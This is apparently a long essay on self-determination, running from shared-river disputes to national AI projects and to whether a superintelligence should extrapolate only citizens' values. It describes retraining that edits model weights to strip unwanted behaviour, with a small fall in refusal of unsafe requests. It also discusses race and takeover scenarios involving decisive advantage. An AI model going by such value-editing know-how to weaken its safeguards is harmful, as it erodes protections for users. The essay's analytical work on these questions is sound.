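A dispute over the Rio Grande shows what happens when a state claims a right and ignores that other states have it too. In 1894 Mexico complained that American farmers were taking so much water from the river that communities downstream might not survive. Judson Harmon, the US attorney general, answered in a legal opinion that every nation has absolute sovereignty within its own territory, so the United States could use the water there as it liked. As Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) point out in *Rivers*, Mexico could have cited its own absolute sovereignty to demand that the river keep flowing into its territory. Harmon's principle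 therefore gave the two countries incompatible rights.

The American government negotiated instead of acting on his opinion, and in 1906 promised to deliver 60,000 acre-feet of water a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot). The following year the US Supreme Court considered a similar dispute between Kansas and Colorado. It started from the "equality of right" of the two states, neither of which could impose its laws on the other, and concluded that they had to divide the water equitably.

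A nationalist can escape the argument by denying step 1 and saying that his nation matters more than others. He then has to give up the appeal to a right of peoples and explain why his nation is special in terms a foreigner has some reason to accept, which liberal nationalists do not want to do.

Nearly all defenders of self-determination think colonized peoples had a complaint against the empires that beat them. They must therefore think the right protects a people from defeat as well as allowing it to compete for control. If self-determination were only an equal right to compete, like the right of every runner in a race to try to win though only one will, the winners would not wrong the losers, and colonized peoples would have had no complaint.

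The argument rules out conquest but gives little guidance on smaller losses. A country that wins export markets from its neighbour leaves the neighbour poorer and perhaps with fewer choices, but the neighbour still governs itself. The argument needs a further principle to determine how much one people may reduce another's control before it does wrong.

### Interference and domination

In *Self-determination as non-domination*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) criticizes the usual conception of self-determination, which she calls self-determination as *non-interference*. This conception takes the sovereign state as its model. On this view, a group determines itself if it controls a sphere in which nobody else has authority, and outsiders respect its self-determination by staying out.

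Her main objection is that a powerful country can control a weaker one without interfering in it. Her example is the United States and Mexico. The US government only occasionally tries to meddle in Mexico's internal decisions, but the two economies depend on each other and the United States is much more powerful, so decisions made there limit what Mexico's government and citizens can do. Non-interference does not help people inside the group either, since a government can dominate its own minorities while telling other countries not to interfere.

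Young prefers to understand self-determination as *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. On this view, a people should be able to set and pursue its own goals, and outsiders should normally leave it alone. But if outsiders think its actions harm them, they may claim a right to negotiate over those actions. Peoples whose actions regularly affect one another need a joint body that gives them equal status and has procedures for settling such disputes. Peoples too poor to govern themselves or negotiate effectively should get support.

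Young develops this view from the situation of indigenous peoples. Hardly any of them want to secede, and most live in scattered communities among other people, so a sovereign territory would not suit them. But they want authority over land and resources as well as schools and language. Young thinks many other peoples are in a similar position. She applies her view to Israelis and Palestinians, who live close together and share scarce water. She supports a Palestinian state as a step forward, but her ideal is a federation of smaller Jewish and Palestinian units.

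Domination can be hard to detect because the dominant party may have no occasion to use its power. *Exploitation and global poverty* (Buckinx, 2011) discusses this problem in a review of a book on American power. The United States may make no threats against a country because it has no power there, or because the country happens to be doing what the United States wants. In the second case, the country's freedom lasts only as long as the two governments agree. A state with a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to dominate every other actor, would put everyone else in that position, however well it behaved.

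The joint bodies in Young's ideal can themselves become a means of domination. If a country of 80 million and a country of 400,000 have equal status in one, each citizen of the small country has far more influence than each citizen of the large one. If the body decides by population instead, the large country can outvote the small one every time. Requiring both to agree would let either block the other's plans. Federations live with compromises between these rules, so the problem does not defeat Young's ideal.

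Young also rejects nationalism, which she associates with sovereignty, the exclusion of outsiders and the oppression of members. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* calls this rejection untenable. Young wants disadvantaged groups to have enough autonomy to develop their own voice, and applying that idea to the whole world seems to lead to a kind of nationalism. The criticism has some force, but it also suggests that nationalists could accept much of what she says. Miller already allows for self-determination short of sovereignty. He could agree that nations need joint institutions with their neighbours, while still thinking that shared nationality is what holds each nation together.

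### When being affected gives a person a say

In *Self-determination and the all-affected principle*, Stilz argues against the principle that everyone a decision affects should have a right to take part in making it. One reason for the principle is that if harmful effects give outsiders a claim to negotiate, perhaps any important effect should give them a vote. Stilz defines taking part as having some direct influence, such as a vote. A kind monarch's subjects would not be taking part, because he could listen to them and consider their interests without giving them any power over his decisions.

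She begins with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, and anyone else who hopes to marry one of them. Hardly anyone thinks they should all vote on whom she marries. The men should have no vote at all, not even one that counts for less than hers. The decision is hers, though she ought to be considerate about how she turns them down.

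Organizations can have similar rights. In 2016 Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants, more than all its students and academic staff combined, so if applicants could vote on admissions, they could have admitted themselves. Stilz extends the point to political communities. She imagines the Navajo Nation choosing whether its elementary schools will teach in English or Navajo. The choice would affect the incomes of textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but she thinks only the Navajo have the right to make it.

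These cases depend on a prior view about what each person or group is entitled to control. The rejected suitors lose something they badly wanted but never had a right to. If the woman locked one of them in her cellar, she could not defend herself by saying that her private life was her own affair. Stilz accepts limits of this kind for groups too. Harvard may not reject people because of their race, and a people may not make decisions that seriously harm outsiders or threaten their essential rights.

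Even then, Stilz does not think a vote is always the right protection. She imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. A joint electorate would contain about 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians, and if the Peruvians cared mainly about jobs, the smoke would continue with a democratic mandate. An international commission that heard from both sides and allowed appeals might protect the Bolivians better. As Stilz says, this depends on the circumstances, since a different voting rule might also protect them, and an appointed commission might favour the stronger government.

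Defenders of the all-affected principle often say that people need a vote on whatever affects them in order to govern their own lives. Stilz answers that a vote among billions gives nobody control over their own life. If friends at a restaurant vote on what each of them will eat, each has less control over her meal than if she had ordered for herself. On her account, people govern themselves by sharing a commitment to a common political project, and most of humanity has no such project. She leaves open a different argument for votes, that denying people an equal say treats them as inferiors. That argument may be more troubling for a powerful nation, because its decisions could make foreigners look and feel like subjects even if it did them no material harm.

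Nationalists can add that almost every policy affects foreigners. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowing becomes more expensive in Brazil. When Germany subsidizes solar panels, it changes their price in other countries. If everyone affected by a decision had a vote on it, nearly every decision would need a worldwide electorate and no nation could govern itself. This is a strong reply to the all-affected principle, so critics of national power must show more than that a policy affects outsiders.

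But the reply does not show that a nation may do whatever it likes to foreigners as long as it is also governing itself. Critics can point to how much control the affected people keep. After an American rate rise, Brazil can change its own interest rates, taxes and spending. Its options may be worse than before, but it still chooses among them. A country whose only river has stopped flowing cannot restore the water by changing its own policies. Many cases fall in between, and a poor country with large debts may have little more room to respond to a rate rise than to a drought. The test is therefore rough, but it separates ordinary side effects from decisions that leave another people no choice.

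The remaining question is who judges where a nation's rights end. Some theorists think a global democracy should, since everyone has a stake in how the world is divided up. Stilz replies that a world electorate would lose its authority if it voted to abolish Navajo self-government. That is a reason to limit a global majority's power, but it doesn't give any nation the right to judge its own case. Stilz suggests courts and oversight bodies, perhaps with guaranteed representation for non-Western states. On her view, foreigners who have no vote on a nation's decision may still be entitled to an independent ruling on whether the nation had the right to make it.

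### The limits liberal nationalists accept

Miller (2005) argues in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* that a government has a strict duty not to violate foreigners' basic rights, even when violating them would greatly benefit its own citizens. In his view, it may favor its citizens only when deciding whom to help or protect.

In *National responsibility and global justice*, Miller (2008) also requires nations to deal fairly with each other. His account of global justice includes protecting everyone's basic human rights and not imposing exploitative terms on weaker countries. Meeting these demands could be expensive, and he thinks there may be a "justice gap" between what poor people abroad can rightly claim and what citizens of rich countries must give up to provide it. Fairness to foreigners can also conflict with justice at home, for example over trade or the environment, and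 he offers no simple rule about which comes first.

A nation may therefore often favour its own citizens over outsiders, but not by harming outsiders itself. A government that cannot afford both a pension scheme and famine relief abroad may choose the pensions, but it may not fund them by causing a famine.

Miller's opposition to global equality does not remove these limits. He argues elsewhere that inequality between countries is not unjust in itself but can matter because of its effects. A liberal nationalist who does not think all nations should be equally rich could therefore still object to one nation becoming vastly more powerful than the rest, because the others might lose the ability to insist on fair terms or to run their own affairs.

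*Globalizing Justice*, the book Buckinx reviews, is by the American philosopher Richard W. Miller, not the liberal nationalist David Miller. Richard Miller also defends special concern for compatriots, which he bases on their loyalty to shared institutions. As Buckinx explains, he still thinks Americans owe the world's poor a great deal because of how the United States treats them. Some of these duties come from exploitation. He thinks it is wrong to use people's weak bargaining position to get them to accept drudgery or poverty unworthy of human dignity. Other duties come from unfair trade negotiations, careless damage to the climate and the use of American power to prop up violent governments.

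Richard Miller also answers the complaint that a rich country cannot afford to help foreigners because it has poor people of its own. He replies that its rich citizens owe something to both groups. If the government helps its own poor with money it owes the poor abroad, foreigners bear a cost that rich citizens should bear. So even the spending claim is weaker than it looks when a country's wealthy could easily pay more.

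Some critics doubt that a nationalist can consistently accept these limits. Seven (2017), in *David Miller's Nationalism*, argues that Miller's belief in human rights is inconsistent with his method. Miller starts from the attachments people have and wants moral theory to fit what motivates them. But human rights protect people we may have no attachment to. If the rights of distant strangers can bind us regardless of our feelings, it is unclear why theories that ask us to treat everyone impartially are too demanding.

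Miller defines his position by saying that relations between people are "part of the basic subject matter of ethics", so he can reasonably answer that universal rights are another part. Leaving strangers alone also takes much less motivation than caring about them as much as one's neighbours. Neither point, however, explains why rights should override national loyalty when the two conflict. Someone could avoid the problem by giving up universal rights, but then one nation's survival could justify anything it does to another, and few self-described liberals would accept that.

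### A dam on a shared river

Suppose an upstream country plans a dam to bring electricity to its poorest region. The river continues into a drier country, where farmers need its water for their crops.

The spending claim justifies much of this. The upstream country may use its taxes to build the dam and supply its own villages first, and the farmers downstream have no right to cheap electricity. But the river, unlike the money, does not simply belong to the upstream country. Partiality towards its own villagers does not determine how much of the water they are entitled to use.

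The self-rule claim covers the choice between a dam and a gas plant, electricity prices, and the arrangements for people who have to move out of the valley. These choices may affect the downstream country, which might sell gas to the plant, but being affected in this way doesn't entitle it to a vote.

The amount of water that crosses the border is a different matter, because an upstream government that fills its reservoir during a drought could ruin the harvest next door. It could defend this only if it had a right to decide for others, and neither its duties to its villagers nor its right to govern itself gives it one. David Miller holds that it must not take water that people downstream need to survive. He treats dividing the rest as a question of fairness, but has no formula for it. Stilz would forbid serious harm and let an international body enforce the limit, whereas Young would have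 the two countries manage the river together as equals.

The downstream country cannot settle the matter alone either. In the 1950s France wanted to generate electricity by diverting water from Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, which flows into Spain. France promised to return the water to the river before the border, but Spain claimed that the project still needed its consent. In 1957 an arbitration tribunal disagreed. As Criddle and Fox-Decent describe the ruling, a Spanish veto would have let Spain dominate France by blocking projects on French soil for any reason. But France had to consult Spain in good faith and accommodate Spanish interests as far as it could while pursuing its own, and the tribunal found that it had done so.

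Spain also objected that the project would make it depend on France for its water. The tribunal took this seriously but thought France could not cut off the supply without seriously harming itself. This would not fully reassure someone who cares about domination, because France's interests could change. The legal duties to consult and to submit to arbitration protected Spain more reliably.

Later law is similar. The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 requires states to use shared rivers equitably, take appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to one another, exchange information and settle disputes peacefully. Only 40 states had joined it by early 2025, though Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that its duties of cooperation also bind other states as customary law. Downstream states can overreach too. Egypt claims more than 55% of the Nile's annual flow, based partly on colonial-era treaties,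 although ten other countries share the basin.

Cooperation between governments does not always protect the people who live by a river. With their neighbours' cooperation, states along the Mekong have built more than 300 dams since the early 1990s. These dams threaten the rice and fish that over 60 million people depend on. If the upstream and downstream governments reached an agreement, neither could complain that the other had imposed its will, but the farmers might still have a complaint against both.

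The timing of the dam also matters, because a government that finishes it before offering to negotiate leaves its neighbour very little to negotiate about. But negotiations over a river can last for decades. Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that once talks reach a deadlock, a state may take provisional steps to protect its interests, provided it tells the other states what it is doing, keeps talking and avoids works that could do them permanent harm.

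## How states already build national values into AI

Governments already make a version of the self-rule claim about AI. Many want systems that their own institutions can run, and some want those systems to reflect the country's values. Most of these projects aim to serve people in the country that builds them, so they are more like domestic policy choices than actions that impose on other countries.

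### Owning the machines and choosing the values

"Sovereign AI" can refer to several kinds of control. The paper *Sovereign AI*, by two employees of the consulting firm Accenture writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes control over data, computing power, models and norms. Control over norms means building local languages, values and cultural priorities into a system. A country can have some of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a ministry could keep all its files on domestic servers and still use a chatbot whose answers about religion or free speech were shaped by a company in California.

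The paper gives a formula for a country's sovereignty, S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N, where D, C, M and N are scores from 0 to 1 for data, computing power, models and norms, and the weights reflect the government's priorities. Because the formula adds the scores together, a government can raise its total by buying chips while leaving foreign norms in place. The score for norms is N = 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how well the country turns money into results, so it doesn't depend on whether citizens accept the norms. Spending more on norms does not make a people more self-governing if somebody else chose the norms, though the score may be good enough for planning a budget.

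Particular disputes have pushed some countries towards controlling the norms in AI models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 called the ownership of Dokdo disputed. South Korea controls these islets, Japan claims them, and the South Korean government denies that there is a dispute. The answer prompted Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national view of history. But a model that hid Japan's claim would leave Koreans less informed without giving them more control over their affairs. Language is a better reason for a national model, because people who cannot use a system in their own language have little control over what it does for them. Singapore's SEA-LION models reportedly handle Indonesian languages better than the leading commercial models do.

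### A constitution that records disagreement

*Living constitutions* offers a detailed plan for letting a public write a model's norms. It uses Denmark as its example, and the procedure is a loop:

1. The first draft borrows from sources that already have some authority. They include Danish and European law, the professional ethics of doctors, journalists and social workers, and a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes put the welfare society, freedom and trust at the top of their values.
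2. Citizens propose new provisions and challenge existing ones, partly in response to how the model behaves.
3. A committee of citizens and model developers decides what goes in.
4. Developers train the model on the text, and the committee returns to disputed provisions at regular reviews.

The committee marks a provision as settled if nobody has a material objection, and as underdetermined if it has deliberately left the matter open. It marks a provision as contested if an identifiable group still disagrees after informed discussion and the disagreement is about values, not facts. The constitution then includes both the majority's and the minority's wording, with equal standing. The same committee drafts both, because separate drafters would probably leave the minority with the worse text.

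An earlier experiment handled disagreement differently, by leaving out statements that divided groups of participants. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for its chatbot or add their own, according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). About half of the 75 principles in the resulting constitution overlapped with the company's own. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that a model trained on the public's constitution performed as well as the original and was less biased. One of the omitted statements would have put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, according to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The public's constitution therefore leaves open the kind of question on which political communities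 differ. Anthropic also consulted only Americans, although people in many countries use its chatbot.

The Danish procedure would keep both statements, but so far it has only been proposed and simulated. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. Some citizens are bad actors, who either propose harmful provisions or flood the committee with bogus objections. A run succeeds if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded with up to 55% bad actors when they proposed harmful provisions, and with up to 80% when they only flooded the committee with objections.

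Much of this robustness comes from assuming that every developer means well. When three-quarters or more of the citizens were bad actors, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% if they held half, and zero if they held a quarter. The committee was therefore safest when citizens had little power. If the developers had bad intentions instead, giving them more seats would presumably make things worse.

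The simulation also treats each provision as either harmful or harmless and has no separate groups of citizens, so it cannot show how a religious or linguistic minority would fare. In the simulated version, an objection enters the constitution only if at least half the committee accepts it as genuine, so a minority needs many votes from outside the group just to have its dissent recorded.

The plan's national setting is also in tension with its standard of legitimacy. *Living constitutions* follows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in holding that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them, and that standard also covers people outside Denmark. The paper partly allows for this by leaving conflicts with other countries' laws unresolved, because a constitution that settled them would claim an authority it lacks. The tension hardly matters for a Danish tax assistant,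 since nearly everyone affected lives in Denmark, but the paper's standard would require foreigners to take part if a system had large effects abroad.

### The Swiss charter

Switzerland has built a model, Apertus. According to USI's *Apertus* (2025), its developers include the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, and the Swiss Confederation helped fund it. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles on matters such as preventing harm, collective decision-making and human agency. The instructions that accompany the model are more recognizably Swiss. The version reproduced in LM Studio's *Apertus 2509* directs it to emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles and to respect the country's linguistic diversity.

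The developers surveyed people on whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, average approval was 97.3%, and the least popular article, on respecting the limits of professional competence, got 92.6%. Counting neutral answers lowers the average to 90.8%. The published percentages differ in steps of about half a point, which suggests that only around 185 people answered each question.

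It is less clear what they were supporting. The developers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but hardly anyone opposes chatbots preventing harm, and Brazilians might have approved just as strongly. A people can govern itself by the same rules as its neighbours, so the bigger problem is that respondents judged finished articles without seeing any alternatives. When asked to rank the articles, they put knowledge and reasoning first, while collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss of the eleven, came out among the less important.

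The developers used another AI model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to apply the charter in training. Qwen read the charter and gave Apertus's possible answers on controversial issues scores from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best answers in pairs, and the developers used the results to train Apertus. To check Qwen's scoring, they had an AI make good answers worse step by step and tested whether the scores fell. This shows that Qwen can detect a bad answer, but not that it interprets "respectful communication" as Swiss people do. Survey respondents approved the charter's wording, but a Chinese company's model applied it to particular cases. In slides from May 2026, project co-lead Schlag (2026) describes using a range of open models as judges and no direct human feedback. Using several judges makes the outcome depend less on any one company.

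### Changing the values of a finished model

In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) call an organization "sovereign" if it can build, run and govern its own AI. Their organization is Thomson Reuters, a news and legal information company. They retrained Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download, to follow the Public AI Constitution. An open project develops this document with contributions from the public, and anyone may adapt it. The company chose to use the document, which has no mandate from any national public.

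The retraining had two stages. In the first, the researchers compared the model's internal activity on politically sensitive prompts with its activity on neutral ones. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's internal space associated with the unwanted behaviour. They edited the model's weights to reduce its output along that direction, choosing the edit's location to affect other abilities least. In the second stage, experts and other AI models rewrote some of the model's answers to fit the constitution, and the researchers trained the model to favour the rewritten versions.

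Five AI judges graded answers on geopolitically contested topics. The retrained models gained about 75 points on a 100-point scale, while their general ability changed by no more than a point. Their refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points. The score depends on what the judges count as balanced, and Chinese officials might say that the retraining added a bias. Chen and colleagues describe full adherence to the constitution as an aspiration.

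The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, although total development cost about $40 million. A small state could probably afford to replace a foreign model's values, even without its own chip industry or control over the model's original training data.

But other people can do the same to a state's model once it is public. *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, SATW's interview with the ethicist Ning Wang, says that each adaptation of Apertus could cause its values to drift. This matters much more to a government that hopes to spread its values by giving a model away than to one that only wants to control what its own offices use.

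### Values by regulation

Since August 2023, the Chinese government has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity.

A technical standard from 2024 turns this into tests. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot comply by making its model refuse to discuss China at all.

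China's regulator published a draft of the 2023 rules for comment and softened several rules, but it did not ask the public which values to include. The Communist Party had already adopted a list of twelve values in 2012. The list includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, which Danish and Swiss drafters could endorse too. The main differences are who decides what those values require and whether citizens can reject the decision.

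### Which countries' values models reflect

One argument for national models is that existing ones favour some countries' values over others. *Living constitutions* cites Sukiennik and colleagues (2025), who gave ten models a questionnaire on cultural values and compared the answers with human scores for 20 countries. The models matched the United States best, and even Chinese models matched it better than they matched China. But the answers tended towards the middle of the range, so the models did not simply reproduce an American outlook. Atari and colleagues (2023) compared GPT's answers with those of people in 65 countries. They found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. The correlation was strong (−0.70), but OpenAI has since replaced the models they tested.

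On Chen and colleagues' test of political neutrality, however, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 83.8%. Three Chinese models scored much lower: Qwen3.5 got 51.5%, Kimi K3 33.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.3%. But GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, scored 91%, so a model's country of origin does not determine its score. Thomson scored highest, at 97.3%, but its own developers ran the test.

A model may therefore lean towards American values on everyday matters and towards Beijing's position on some political ones. How a question is written can also change the answer. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that two models answered questions about Taiwan's status differently depending on which Chinese script was used. A single score for a model's "national values" can hide much of this variation.

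### How far this counts as self-determination

The self-determination case for these systems is fairly strong, mainly because they have so little effect on anyone abroad. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses the Swiss model to translate sensitive official documents, and that a newsroom in Basel uses it to prepare local political news. If Swiss voters dislike the results, they can put pressure on the public institutions that run the project. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) contrasts this publicly controlled project with the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also publishes its data and code.

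A country that doesn't set its own norms for AI will usually get a company's norms instead. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that a thorough corporate constitution seems to resolve questions that should stay open to public debate. A national constitution for AI could also settle questions too early, but citizens would have a better claim to reopen them.

Foreigners can download Apertus and change it, or ignore it, which they could not do with a superintelligence. Current AI, an international initiative that began at the 2025 Paris summit, chose Apertus for a prototype chatbot, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Like Liechtenstein with the Swiss franc, Current AI agreed to use Apertus and can switch to something else.

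All of these systems encode norms that people or governments hold now, rather than extrapolating citizens' wishes as CEV would. The informed discussion in the Danish plan is a small step toward extrapolation, but real people still have to change their minds and say so. That makes the democratic case easier to assess, because citizens can look at what the model does and object to it.

Governments may still speak for their peoples without asking them. Stilz holds that affirmation counts only if people are free to withhold it, so even very high approval of core socialist values would not show that Chinese citizens had authorized their government's choice. That doesn't mean an American company has a better claim to choose for them.

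Democracies have a milder version of the problem. In an EPFL AI Center survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly and 42% trusted the Swiss authorities. People can also trust researchers to develop AI responsibly without authorizing them to write down the nation's values.

Minorities have a more specific complaint, that high average approval can hide their opposition. Romansh speakers make up less than 1% of the Swiss population, so every one of them could reject an article of the charter with almost no effect on the result. Some minorities also see the state as the outsider. Yew and colleagues note that Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed ownership and control of their data against the federal government since 1998. A "Canadian" model that used this data without their agreement would be hard to describe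 as an exercise of their self-determination.

One remedy is to have several models. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* presents tools that let any group, not only a state, write a constitution for an open model. This could work well for chatbots, since a Romansh school and a Zurich bank do not need the same one. It would work less well for a system that decides welfare claims, because everyone in the country is subject to the same rules.

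"Sovereignty" may also be a sales term. Yew and colleagues point out that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models to governments. They compare this with the twentieth-century concessions that gave American and British companies control of oil production in the Middle East while the host countries stayed formally sovereign. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies offer to supply one. But a government can become dependent on a supplier as well as a buyer. A practical test is whether the government could change the model's values without the seller's permission. Switzerland could do this with Apertus, because its institutions hold the model's weights, code and training data. A ministry that rents a closed model from a foreign company can usually change only what the company allows,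 even if the servers are in its own capital.

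## Arguments for and against extrapolating only citizens' values

Unlike the Swiss language model, which foreigners can ignore, a superintelligence that reshaped the world around what Swiss citizens would want on reflection would affect everyone. To justify building one, a state would need good reasons for leaving noncitizens out of the extrapolation base, the group whose values the system extrapolates. Most published arguments about the base concern small teams of programmers, so applying them to a state requires some inference.

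### Why Yudkowsky would include everyone

Yudkowsky thinks the people who build a superintelligence "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Solving a technical problem first is no evidence of having better values. He also objects to building the AI around the wisest people, because the programmers would pick those people using their own idea of wisdom, which he calls taking over the world by proxy. A government that builds an AI around its own citizens' values usually doesn't even claim that they are the wisest people.

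He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If it will serve only the people in its base, everyone else has a reason to stop it or to build their own first. Governments may already think this way. Goldstein and Salib (2025) report that participants in the race between the United States and China believe the winner will "rule the world". The Future of Life Institute warns that if one superpower seemed about to gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would probably take pre-emptive military action. A citizens-only base would give rivals more to fear, because they could not expect the AI to consider their wishes after losing.

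A humanity-wide base would reduce this fear only if rivals believed the project was using one. A foreign government cannot easily tell which base a secret project uses, and a state that expected to win could promise to include everyone and then change its mind. So this argument supports commitments that others can check at least as much as it supports any particular base. Yudkowsky is also cautious about the argument, and says he doesn't know whether projects that all wanted to avoid a fight would have anything left to fight over.

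His third argument is that he should follow the advice he would give al-Qaeda terrorists if they were building a superintelligence. He also imagines the question from their side. Suppose al-Qaeda had programmers clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about getting it wrong, and one of them asked what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one, so that even he would not ruin the future of Islam. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They would need advice he could accept that would also correct mistakes he didn't know he was making. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to act on what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims.

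A nationalist might try to pass this test with a rule that names no country, such as "every builder should extrapolate only his compatriots' values". But an American who recommended this rule would have to accept a Chinese project following it if China built the AI first, and few Americans would. They might accept it if each country's AI governed only that country, so the rule is much easier to defend for a system with only domestic effects than for one that affects everybody.

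Even if one builder follows good advice, a rival may not, and the test will not persuade a builder who doesn't care whether his reasons would satisfy anyone else. Similarly, the argument from symmetry works only against a nation that claims a right belonging to all peoples.

### Whether "everyone alive" is the natural group to agree on

Arbital's page adds that people with different values should be able to agree on the base in advance. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and Bob wants it to follow his. Alice could seek Carol's support by arguing that, on reflection, the two of them would want similar things, but Carol would do better to have her own wishes included. The page concludes that including everyone now alive is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It,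 Everyone Dies also recommends including everyone now alive, as the "obvious default coordination point" but not necessarily as an ideal.

A reader replies in a comment on Arbital's page that other weightings are just as natural. In the reader's examples, Carol, who is rich, wants to weight people by their present influence, Dennis wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count future generations. The reader also asks what a person who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do to be fair. People would have reasonable complaints whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left everything where it was.

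The comment also questions whether equal weights would keep the peace. They would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to obstruct the project. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it seems more natural to give each person enough influence to keep them cooperating. States are an even clearer case. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and a much larger share of its wealth and weapons, so its government might fight to avoid equal weights. A base designed purely to prevent conflict would probably give powerful states extra weight, but it would not be limited to one country's citizens, because that would give every other power a reason to resist.

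Arbital's page also has trouble justifying a base that includes all humans but no other mammals. It suggests that we might be wrong to think mammals matter, and that if they do matter, people will look after them on reflection, so animals' strange wishes don't need a share of control. The page admits that the AI's builders could say the same about the rest of humanity. It replies that mammals neither contribute to the project nor get angry at people who try to take over the world.

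This makes inclusion depend on the ability to cause trouble. The page's proposal still includes small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, mainly because ignoring living people who are powerless would be nasty. That moral reason matters more the stronger the builder is. A state with a decisive advantage has little to fear from anyone's anger, so it would need a moral reason to include foreigners.

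### A veto for the people who paid

Arbital's page considers what should happen if most people turn out to be selfish even on reflection. In its example, 90% of humanity would choose a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. It suggests a check by the project's contributors:

1. The AI works out what everyone on earth would want.
2. It then works out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses this only to accept or reject the first result.
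3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out any part of people's extrapolated wishes that would act without concern for others if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors accept or reject the new result. If they reject this one too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors cannot amend either result. The AI also disregards any tactical reason they have for rejecting the first, such as hoping to like the second better.

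A state could build an AI that acts on what humanity as a whole would want, but give its own citizens a veto. Citizens could then avoid paying for an outcome they found abhorrent without choosing the world's future. The veto would still favour them, since no other nation would have one, and using it could deprive everybody of the AI's benefits. But foreigners have much less cause to complain if a state refuses to switch on its AI than if it uses the AI to rule them. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about programmers, allowing them "off switches" but not "steering wheels".

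The third step is meant to leave nobody with a fair complaint, since a person who would have ignored others can hardly object to being ignored. A citizen who prefers a citizens-only base but still cares about foreigners' welfare would keep her place.

### Choosing a better group

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, the 2011 LessWrong post, defends a narrower base and suggests Nobel laureates, preferably without the winners of the peace prize. It gives several reasons:

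- Scanning seven billion brains may be impossible long after scanning a few becomes feasible, and many people would refuse.
- People who resemble one another have fewer conflicting wishes, so the AI is more likely to find something they agree on.
- Laureates are more likely than humanity in general to want good things on reflection.
- Leaving people out is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the happiness and suffering at stake.

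One reader objected that laureates differ from other people mainly in intelligence, which extrapolation is meant to supply anyway. Being good at chemistry is also poor evidence of good character. Another reader mentioned using a random sample, which would solve most of the practical problem without favouring anybody.

Ease of scanning, agreement and good character are even weaker reasons for extrapolating only a nation's citizens. A hundred million citizens are hard to scan, they disagree about most things, and nobody selected them for their character. If scanning everyone were too expensive, the state could scan a random sample of humanity instead.

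The post's reply to the al-Qaeda test is more useful to a nationalist. The post says it would prefer al-Qaeda to extrapolate the values of all humanity rather than those of its own chosen group, but it also judges laureates to be better than humanity and al-Qaeda's group to be worse. A liberal democracy could likewise judge its own citizens to be better than those of a dictatorship. This position is consistent, and it may well be right about the two systems of government. But it relies on a claim to have better values, and peoples are supposed to have a right to self-determination whether or not their values are better. A state that relies on this argument would also have to accept that a more enlightened neighbour had a stronger claim to decide for the world.

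### The national case at its strongest

A better argument does not depend on citizens being wiser than anyone else. No published work seems to set it out in full, but liberal nationalist ideas suggest something like this:

1. Citizens pay for the project and bear the costs if it fails.
2. They have duties to one another that they don't have to everyone.
3. Their government gets its authority from them and may use it only on their behalf.
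4. A humanity-wide base would make them a small minority in decisions about their own country.
5. Decent citizens would want outsiders treated well anyway, so outsiders lose little by being left out.

The first step is only partly true, because a superintelligence that went wrong would also harm foreigners, who did not agree to the risk. Paying for something gives people a claim to its benefits, but not authority over everyone it affects. A city that builds a bridge may charge tolls, but it can't make laws for the towns where the drivers who use it live. Duties to compatriots have a similar limit, since they concern how a nation uses what it already controls.

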